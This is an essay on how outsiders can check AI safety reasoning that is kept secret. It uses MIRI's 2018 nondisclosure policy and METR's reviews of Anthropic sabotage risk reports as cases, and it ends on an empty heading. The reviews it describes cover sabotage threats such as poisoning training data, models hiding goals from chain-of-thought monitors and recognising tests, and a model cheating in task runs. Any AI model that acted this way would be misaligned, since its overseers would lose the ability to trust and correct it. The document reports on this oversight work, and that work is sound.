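# Checking withheld AI safety reasoning without publishing it in full

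## Why AI safety reasoning is withheld and what secrecy costs

AI safety researchers and developers sometimes state a conclusion publicly but withhold the reasoning behind it, whether the argument or the evidence. For example, a developer may announce that a new model is safe enough to release without publishing the tests, or a research group may report progress on a hard problem without describing its method. Withholding the reasoning can be justified, since a full account may help someone misuse a model or expose a flaw that nobody has fixed. But researchers normally test a claim by letting outsiders look for errors in it, which outsiders can't do properly without seeing the reasoning.

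Four practices can partly substitute for publishing safety reasoning in full. Trusted outsiders can read the full argument in confidence. Testers can work with models and staff under an agreement. The holder of the reasoning can publish it late. The holder can also publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes a document's text without revealing it, and release the document later. The losses these practices must make up for are easiest to see where an organisation stopped publishing.

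### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, decided to keep most of its new results internal. MIRI works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Under the policy, which MIRI (2018) called "nondisclosed-by-default", it releases a result only if someone explicitly decides to, usually because they expect a particular safety benefit.

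The policy mainly covered a research programme that MIRI had announced the year before. MIRI described the programme's aims quite freely but kept the technical content internal. Its researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments. They wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell.

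Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed the announcement and gave quite different kinds of reasons for secrecy. One was that work clarifying alignment might also help somebody build powerful AI sooner. Soares used two comparisons from mathematics to show why this is hard to foresee. Interval arithmetic replaces a single computed number with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes no computation faster, and an alignment insight like it would be safe to spread as widely as possible. Probability theory alone is not enough to distinguish a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it throughout. Since nobody can say in advance which of the two a new insight will resemble, Soares argued for delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

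The other reasons had more to do with speed. Writing papers takes time away from research, and early notes are of little use to others. Physicists, for example, found Michael Faraday's laboratory journals less useful than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. Researchers who expected to publish had also begun to avoid ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its safety only when someone proposed to release it.

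Soares added that he was trying to convey what he believed, and not necessarily why, so even the public case for secrecy left out some of its argument.

MIRI said it expected secrecy to bring more trouble recruiting, less benefit to researchers elsewhere, less scientific feedback from visitors and outside scholars, more difficulty raising money from donors who could no longer tell whether the work deserved support, and the inconvenience of keeping secrets. It hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment, and Soares was not much worried about the loss to other researchers. He expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full.

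Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, reported that MIRI was the first research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it would show what happens when an organisation does this. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, had mixed views, often within a single comment. Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) linked to the announcement there. In the comments, Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building up a research field but sensible for a group that had chosen to concentrate on research alone. Donald Hobson worried about newcomers, who prepare for such work by reading what MIRI has published. Another commenter, about to write a dissertation on neighbouring questions, expected to duplicate insights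 that MIRI already had, but still thought the policy might be right.

### How funders judged the work

A donor who funds withheld research on trust rewards anyone who claims to have an important secret, including people who have nothing, but refusing to fund it gives researchers a reason to publish things they believe to be dangerous. A large funder could instead review the research privately, and small donors could follow its lead. Something like this seems to have happened with MIRI, though the review was shallower than the donors who followed may have supposed.

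The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had supported MIRI since 2016. Its first grant, made well before the new policy, was $500,000. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the research agenda and said the technical quality of the work was hard to evaluate, even though most of it was then public. In 2017 it increased the grant to $3.75 million over three years.

Three months after MIRI's announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended giving it a further $2,652,500 over two years, a sum that includes a top-up from November 2019. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) says that Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the figure. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes the procedure. Staff and trusted outside advisers reviewed each organisation's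 submitted materials, met to discuss them, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. The description does not make clear whether the submitted materials included any of MIRI's undisclosed research.

In an unusual warning, Open Philanthropy said that it was not giving these organisations as much oversight and vetting as it would ideally like, and that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations had gone deeper than they had. A small donor who assumed that Open Philanthropy must have checked these organisations was therefore relying on checks that Open Philanthropy itself described as limited.

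The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from pooled donations, was more direct about relying on trust. The manager who wrote up its $50,000 grant to MIRI in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) rated MIRI among the most competent teams in its field and expressed a lot of trust in its decision-making. The grant was small because MIRI already had enough money, and the manager did not give secrecy as a reason. In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI pointed donors to the work it had written up and gave broad impressions of how the rest was going, but cautioned that the public samples might not represent the whole.

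MIRI had predicted that secrecy would make fundraising harder, but there is no sign that it did with its main supporter, Open Philanthropy. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy's committee decided on a much larger grant, which Open Philanthropy lists as $7,703,750. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists it as $6,243,750 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020). A later top-up like that of 2019 may explain the difference.

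In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Two years earlier, he had written that none of his colleagues expected the research to die soon. Now neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the project to keep it at the centre of their work. Some staff were leaving, others were trying to rescue parts of the programme, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter.

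Soares could not say what had caused the failure, which is more telling than the failure itself, since ambitious research often fails. He named three possible causes, which were MIRI's mistakes in carrying out the work, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. Outside readers are often good at finding flaws in a theory. In the 2018 LessWrong discussion, John Maxwell had suspected a conceptual muddle. He argued that MIRI used the word "optimization" for two different activities, finding the best value of a mathematical function and an agent's efforts to reshape its surroundings. He based this on one sentence of the public announcement. Nobody outside MIRI could tell whether the muddle existed in the private work or did any harm there.

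Openness might not have saved the project, because few people were in a position to correct this work even when they could read it. Soares had complained in 2018 that people who read MIRI's published papers often deeply misunderstood them, and Open Philanthropy's experience in 2016 is further evidence of the problem. Secrecy still removed a chance of correction. The size of that chance is unknown, and outsiders could not work it out afterwards because MIRI announced the failure without releasing the research.

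### Why holders keep quiet

MIRI's worry about speeding up dangerous AI concerns an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. The idea is familiar in biosecurity. David Manheim, another commenter on the LessWrong post, said that people who work to prevent biological threats avoid discussing some of them in public because doing so could prompt bad actors to look into them.

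A second reason is narrower and usually applies for less time. Someone who discovers a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards has found an unpatched flaw, and publishing the prompt while it still works lets anyone use it. Once the developer fixes the flaw, most of the reason for secrecy is gone.

Commercial secrecy protects the holder of the reasoning, not the public. An argument that a model is safe may depend on how the developer trained it, on what data and with how much computing power, all of which competitors would like to know. A holder who would rather publish may also be legally barred from doing so by customer contracts, privacy law, rules on classified information or the confidentiality agreements that outside testers sign.

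The reason for withholding material determines who could safely read it and how long everyone else has to wait. A biologist at a rival company may be well qualified to review a dangerous experiment but should not see a training recipe. An academic with no commercial ties but poor computer security could be safe to trust with the recipe but not the experiment. A flaw needs to stay secret only until it is fixed, and a trade secret loses value as the technology moves on, but instructions for making a weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

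However, outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies, because a redacted paragraph looks the same whatever it contains. Those who withhold reasoning also have an incentive to cite danger, which sounds more responsible than protecting profits or hiding weak or embarrassing results. In its charter, which Axios quoted in its report on MIRI, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing. The prediction may well have been sincere, but readers cannot use such a general statement to tell which papers were withheld for safety reasons.

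An organization may also have several reasons for secrecy at once. MIRI was far more open about its motives than most, and several of them concerned focus and the effort of writing. Axios reported only its fear of helping to create an uncontrolled superintelligent machine. Someone who knew the policy from the news would have thought all the unpublished research was hazardous, but MIRI considered much of it merely half-formed.

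### Arguments, evidence, predictions and models

What a checker needs depends on what the holder has withheld. In 2018, Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, a question about how a reasoning system can trust successors as capable as itself, and promised to publish a paper eventually. The missing item was an argument, which a competent reader can check by reading it and trying hard to find flaws. The holder can show the text to one person in private, and checking it requires no equipment.

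Evidence is harder to check than reasoning. MIRI said it had observed that researchers think more freely in closed retreats, but did not say how many people took part or what they reported. If that observation is wrong, a reader could find no flaw in the reasoning built on it and still reach a false conclusion. Checking the observation requires either the records behind the summary or a repeat of the observation. For a developer's safety tests, those records are the raw transcripts and scores, including those from tests the developer chose not to describe.

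Readers can check a prediction against events without judging the reasoning behind it, as long as its wording and date are beyond dispute. The remark that no one at MIRI expected the research to die soon was a loose prediction, and readers could compare it with the outcome because it was in a public post. If it had stayed in an internal memo, MIRI could have forgotten it or replaced the memo with a more cautious one. A forecaster who must keep a prediction secret can guard against the suspicion of having replaced it by publishing a hash, a short string computed from the text, before the event.

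Reading about a withheld model is a poor substitute for using it. Testers run an unreleased AI system, preferably in versions with the safeguards removed, to find out whether it will help with a cyberattack or behave differently when it detects signs of testing. They need time, computing power and staff who can answer questions.

These often appear together. A risk report contains a developer's argument about how much danger its models pose, cites evidence, usually makes forecasts about the next models, and concerns a system that outsiders may not be able to examine. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed such reports for the developer Anthropic. A reviewer who reads only the text can judge whether the conclusion follows from the stated evidence, but has to take that evidence on trust.

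### Two yardsticks

Two of the costs that MIRI listed in 2018 arise wherever someone withholds reasoning. The first is the loss of feedback from outside scholars. This is a loss of error correction, in which people who didn't write an argument find and fix its mistakes. The second is that donors would struggle to know whether the work deserved support. This is a loss of outside credibility, which is the good reason people have to believe a claim when they cannot see the withheld material.

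In public science, a well-checked claim is usually believable too, because everyone can watch the checking. When the reasoning is secret, a claim can be well checked and still not be believable to outsiders, who can't see how it was checked.

Suppose a mathematician signs a confidentiality agreement, reads a secret proof and finds a false step, which the authors then repair. The agreement forbids her to mention any of it. The claim is now better supported, but the public has no more reason to believe it than before.

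Outsiders had good reason to believe MIRI's December 2020 announcement that its project had failed, because an organisation that depends on donations gains little by inventing a failure. But they had not checked anything, and believing the announcement did not help them learn which of Soares's three explanations was true.

The word "good" in the definition of outside credibility matters because confidence can rest on a misunderstanding. Donors who overestimated how deeply Open Philanthropy had investigated its grantees, for example, may have felt very confident. An arrangement that only reassures people does not meet the definition, and it may leave them worse off than openly acknowledged secrecy, which at least keeps them wary.

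Outsiders can catch errors in safety reasoning without being cleverer than the people who wrote it. Maxwell made a related point in the LessWrong thread when he argued for several independent safety teams, because any one team may overlook a fatal flaw, but all of them are unlikely to overlook the same one. A secretive group can get some of this benefit from colleagues, but they tend to share its assumptions, and flaws in those assumptions are the ones they are least likely to notice.

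### Four questions

Arrangements for checking secret reasoning go by many names, and "independent review" can mean anything from a week with the raw data to a phone call. Four questions help distinguish these arrangements, and MIRI's policy provides a baseline answer to each.

1. Who sees what? The answer should cover the people, their competence and their ties to the holder, as well as the material: a summary, the full text, the underlying records or the model itself. At MIRI the staff saw the research, and Open Philanthropy's committee saw whatever MIRI submitted.

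2. Can they force a correction? A reader who finds a mistake may be able to block a release or withhold an endorsement, or may only be able to send a polite note. Funders could have cut MIRI's budget, which is real power but a blunt tool for repairing a faulty step in a theory.

3. What may they say in public? Outside credibility depends heavily on this, because a verdict that the holder can edit or suppress tells the public little when it is favourable. Open Philanthropy published the size of its grants and an admission about the limits of its vetting. It did not publish a technical verdict on the undisclosed work with them, and MIRI's staff reviewed the grant pages before they appeared.

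4. When, if ever, does the rest come out? A fixed date lets the public catch errors late and gives the holder a reason to be careful early. MIRI set no date. Its results would stay private until someone inside decided otherwise.

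## Confidential review of a written safety argument

In a confidential review, the holder of a withheld argument shows it in full to outsiders who have agreed to keep it secret, and the outsiders publish their judgement of it. METR described the procedure in detail in its reviews of three documents by Anthropic. The first was a pilot risk report from 2025. The other two, both from February 2026, were a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and one section of a company-wide risk report.

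Anthropic wrote the pilot report for practice. The company's safety policy would require a written case about the danger of models pursuing harmful goals of their own only after a model passed a capability threshold, and none had. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company wanted to find the problems in writing such a case, and in having it reviewed, before anything depended on the result.

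The pilot concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 might do this, such as leaking the company's secrets or poisoning the training data of later models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. This conclusion relied heavily on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

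### The 2025 pilot, step by step

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a dated account of the review. A few METR staff had already commented informally on early drafts. The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the draft report, including the passages it planned to redact and the replacement text. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. At first they could not show it to most of their METR colleagues, but later METR's core staff could see it too.

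Anthropic also gave METR some of the material behind the report, including sample data from the tests of Opus 4's behaviour that Anthropic had summarised at the model's release, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that the model fell below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also saw a draft of a parallel review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, about what Apollo had seen in an early version of Opus 4.

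Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist. This is a list of assumptions that an evaluator asks a developer to confirm or deny in writing, with a short explanation for each answer. METR had used a similar list in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The one for Anthropic had ten assumptions, and they fall into roughly three groups:

- Some concerned the model itself. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that no training had quietly reduced a dangerous capability before testing, and that the model had no surprising abilities METR had not heard about.
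- Others concerned the evidence. Anthropic was to confirm that it knew of no reason why the model's test results or written reasoning would be especially misleading, and that it had not seen the model deliberately underperform during training.
- The rest concerned METR's own position, such as whether its access to the model was good enough to bring out the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.

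One of the ten assumptions, which METR asked Anthropic to confirm, was very broad. It stated that Anthropic was not holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. A developer that confirms this falsely has made a specific false statement in writing, which is harder to excuse than silence. METR also asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to Anthropic's employees, some of whom could spot a wrong answer.

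After reading the answers and the unredacted report, METR asked for more detail in five areas. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the automated monitors that watch its models, what the company had learned about a "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early versions of the model, and how it had calculated the growth in computing power between models. It also asked how much training might have affected the chain of thought, the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers or acts. Finally, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage.

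METR then tried to check the checklist answers against what individual employees believed. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews. The interviews were meant for people who had not seen the company's answers. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

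Anthropic read METR's review before publication because the two organisations had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement. METR informally understood that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not vet the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes. The review and Anthropic's safety argument had already gone through several revisions, and METR's final text covered the version of the argument it received on 26 October, two days before publication.

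METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was very low. It also rated the reasoning and evidence for each important claim separately. METR only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 lacked stable dangerous goals and could not hide its reasoning. Readers who never see the unredacted report can therefore tell which parts of the argument METR found weak, which a single favourable verdict would not show. The mixed ratings are also harder to explain as a courtesy to Anthropic.

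### What the questions corrected

The most important correction concerned the chain of thought, which Anthropic relied on partly to argue that Opus 4 was not secretly working against its users. If training has penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, their absence from its chain of thought is weaker evidence that it has none, because the penalty may explain the absence.

In its checklist answers, Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. When METR announced the review, it said its questions had helped Anthropic notice miscommunications among Anthropic staff about how the company's training methods worked.

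Bowman and colleagues wrote that the drafting of the report and the two reviews had led them to revise their account of the threats substantially, and had supported changes to training meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. In the documentation for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic publicly described how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models.

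METR uncovered this mistake by asking Anthropic a precise question about a premise and not accepting a brief answer. Anthropic did the remaining work, and METR did not find the mistake by examining its training records. Reading the draft closely could not have revealed it either, because nothing in the reasoning was wrong if the premise was true. The method works well when a developer is honest but mistaken about itself, though it would have worked much less well with a developer content to repeat its first answer.

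Most of METR's other criticisms did not require confidential access. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) was a sign of its limited competence at complex tasks. METR thought the two had little to do with each other, an objection that any careful reader of the public report could have made. METR noted at the time that the public could check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic had based its case mainly on information it went on to publish. METR added that its own review was particularly useful for the premises that only Anthropic knew about.

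### Why the issue count is not an error count

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. It did not label any issue "critical", its term for issues likely to change that conclusion.

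The drop from 23 issues to 12 does not show how many errors Anthropic fixed. Some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues must have gone. Anthropic also dealt with points that METR had raised in conversation or in other messages, which the count may leave out. An issue here is a disagreement between a reviewer and an author, so it can disappear because the author corrects a mistake, explains something better, supplies missing evidence or persuades the reviewer that there was never a problem. METR did not publish the earlier list, so outsiders cannot tell why each issue disappeared.

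The count also leaves out any errors that both sides missed. Nobody can tell from the reviews how many such errors are likely, so estimating their number requires experiments on reviewers and auditors.

The three significant issues that remained all concerned how much Anthropic could rule out. METR thought Opus 4 might have harmful goals without ever mentioning them in its chain of thought, especially if training had put pressure on that text. It also thought Opus 4 might recognise when its behaviour was being tested, which would make good results less reassuring than Anthropic supposed. Finally, it thought Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage, including poisoning training data. METR still considered the overall risk low, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given no cause for alarm.

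METR could publish these criticisms but could not make Anthropic act on them. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more discussion might have settled some of the disagreements but decided to publish without waiting for it.

### What METR took on trust

One hidden premise concerned effective compute, an estimate of how much computing power a developer would have needed to reach a model's performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It accounts for both larger training runs and better methods. Anthropic used it to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and therefore that experience with the older model was a fair guide to the newer one.

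At first, Anthropic told METR only a little about how it had made the estimates. Later it explained how it had valued improvements in its methods, and whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test fitted the trend from early in training. METR could judge whether the estimation method was sensible, but could not directly verify the estimates, which would probably have required the underlying training records.

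The same applies to much of the checklist. Confirming an assumption in writing makes a company accountable for it but does not show that it is true. Interviews can reveal that staff believe something different from what their employer has told the reviewer, but one interview is a very small sample, and no number of interviews will expose a mistake the staff share. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of recorded model behaviour, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers because the behaviours in the collection did not closely match the ones Anthropic was monitoring for. That may well have been the right decision, but it left METR relying on the evidence Anthropic had supplied.

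When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had needed to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not withstand a developer determined to game the process. An outsider who trusts METR therefore has good reason to believe that the argument holds together if Anthropic's private answers were honest, but much less reason, from the review alone, to believe that they were honest.

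### Judging the redactions

Anthropic gave METR both the original report and the version with its planned cuts, and asked for public comment on the difference. METR judged the cuts on four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much of it.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public.
3. Balance: whether the cuts struck a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in openness.
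4. Materiality: whether any of the removed text mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

The cuts in the pilot report were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models and how one generation differed from the next, along with the state of some internal research. Anthropic said it made the cuts to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR confirmed that everything removed fit at least one of those reasons, and it considered the balance reasonable.

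The only redactions that METR considered important to its assessment were the effective-compute estimates and some details of the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep this content private but recommended summarizing it publicly. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an effective-compute estimate. Readers therefore know that the argument depends on such an estimate and that someone outside the company has seen it, though they don't know the figure.

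Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this. The marks let a reader see which steps of the argument depend on hidden text and treat the rest as complete. Without METR's confirmation, the reader could not be sure that Anthropic had marked every cut. A reviewer who has read the hidden text can also tell the public whether a cut hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

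However, the procedure covers only text that the developer wrote into the report and then removed. If the developer leaves information out of the draft, there is nothing to mark. This became a practical problem in 2026, when METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6. METR learned a good deal of information from private correspondence that was not in the report, and it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included that information.

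### The Opus 4.6 report

By early 2026 the exercise was less hypothetical. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had therefore promised to write a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, and METR began its official review the next day.

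METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes much the same procedure as before, with an unredacted draft, a shared Slack channel and a draft of the internal review. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed that version separately and published both reviews.

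The reviewer again judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. It relied less on Anthropic's argument to reach this verdict than in 2025, and it had two major disagreements with the report.

The first concerned the tests of the model's goals and behaviour. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests, and it knew of real misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. None of this was very serious, but it suggested that the assessment could have missed other things. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests.

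The second was that Anthropic had produced very little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR recommended more rigorous tests and wanted advance predictions of which long tasks the model would fail.

The private exchanges mattered more than in the pilot, or at least METR documented them better. It labelled the issues it had dropped or downgraded because of what Anthropic told it. METR had worried, for example, that some training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of those tasks, and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them but that people had done a basic check of those. METR then reduced the issue from significant to minor.

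In another case, Anthropic told METR that one of the report's experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability to carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised March version, removed two significant and six minor issues. METR withdrew its objections that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of harmful goals and had not stated clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. It also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Several of the minor issues had been requests to explain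 the reasoning behind a single sentence.

The two major disagreements and the "uncertain" rating remained in the second review. Anthropic had improved the explanation in a week, but resolving doubts about whether a model recognises its tests requires new experiments. METR also still wanted Anthropic to restore the pilot report's condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model on a large scale with possibly weaker safeguards.

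METR (2026) advised readers to start with the review of the February version, because it showed what METR thought of the report it first received. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the March version. Publishing both reviews, with a list of the issues removed, was a clear improvement on 2025, when outsiders had only two pairs of numbers.

METR also examined five redactions and thought that none of them deprived the public of much. It objected more to Anthropic's labels this time. Anthropic had attributed four of the cuts to intellectual property, but one of those passages was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had made the fifth for public safety, and METR would have described it as protecting operational security too. METR also thought that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. Only someone who had read the hidden text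 could have made these small corrections.

Anthropic had more explicit control over publication than in the pilot. Anthropic could have confidential details removed from METR's review, in which case METR could disclose that this had happened. The only change was to the wording of one minor issue, which had revealed too much about the differences between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR wants to remove this veto in future and described it as part of a process still being tested.

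An unused veto can still make a reviewer more cautious, and it makes a favourable review less informative. METR had a partial remedy because Anthropic allowed it to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. If METR had announced the review and then published nothing, outsiders would at least have known to ask why.

### The section on automated research

On 6 March, METR began reviewing another document, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It reviewed only the section on automated research and development, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by taking over scientific research. The danger is that AI systems could speed up work on weapons, or on AI itself, too quickly for anyone to respond. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, subjects in which it has no special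 expertise.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most critical of the three. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

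Anthropic's evidence was again the survey of 16 employees, and METR now had the questionnaire. Employees had to say whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at nearly zero would have given the same answer, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. Anthropic explained at the start of the questionnaire that it would use the results to help rule the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought such wording might nudge people towards reassuring answers. It also knew from its earlier experiment with software developers that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

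METR also had a more basic objection to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Even without full automation, AI might speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the direction, and the argument did not rule out that danger.

The reported survey result also contained a factual error. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five of them had at first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR had criticised these follow-ups because they may have put pressure on people, but it accepted that all five had changed their answers. The further details Anthropic shared for the new review showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 participants put the chance that the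 model met the threshold below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one answer was missing.

One missing answer hardly changes the risk. But METR had already read the claim closely, with access to the unredacted report, and still repeated the mistake. The error was discovered only when METR learned the facts behind the summary. Reviewers who see only the text of an argument, even all of it, may miss such errors.

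METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. One covered the report as it stood, and the other assumed corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, including an accurate account of the survey. METR (2026) again recommended the original version to readers. Anthropic once more held a veto and requested no redactions. The section contained no marked redactions for METR to assess either, even though Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished internal tests and monitoring. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

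The table shows the number of issues METR listed before and after each revision. The later figures for the section on automated research are based on the corrections that METR expected.

| Document reviewed | Issues before revision | Issues after revision | METR's view of the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | Agreed, and found the evidence sufficient overall |
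| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | Agreed, partly because of the model's record in public use |
| Automated-research section, 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | Agreed, but found the evidence in the report inadequate |

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time, but Anthropic's argument contributed less and less to that agreement, which the verdicts alone would not show. METR's reliance on public experience also makes such reviews harder to use before a release, because a model that nobody outside the company has used has no public record.

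### When Anthropic must seek outside review

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which made risk reports a regular requirement. Under version 3.4 (2026), in effect from July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and is working towards making outside review of these reports routine. It calls this review an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

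Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it can replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or is dramatically accelerating AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps govern the company) can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

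Requiring a reviewer makes sense where readers cannot check the argument themselves. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and in April METR found Anthropic's evidence on this question inadequate. If Anthropic underestimated a model, it could wrongly conclude that the model did not need the review most likely to expose the mistake.

Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. This lets someone other than Anthropic's management start a review. The Trust had not used this power for the company's August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought the Trust should at least use it next time.

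When a full review takes place, the terms are better than those METR worked under. Reviewers must know how tests of AI models can mislead, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on continuing to work with companies like Anthropic. Several reviewers may divide the report, as long as at least one sees each section. Anthropic can withhold text from them only for legal reasons, not merely because the text is sensitive.

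The reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They assess the same things METR did, including the four questions about redactions.

The outside reviewers cannot block the report or the release plans that depend on it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve both. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but has not committed to this. The policy also sets no date for publishing the redacted passages.

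Anthropic must also give the unredacted final report to at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns if they think the public version leaves out too much. Before July 2026, the rule was to show the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

### Reviewing a case and building one

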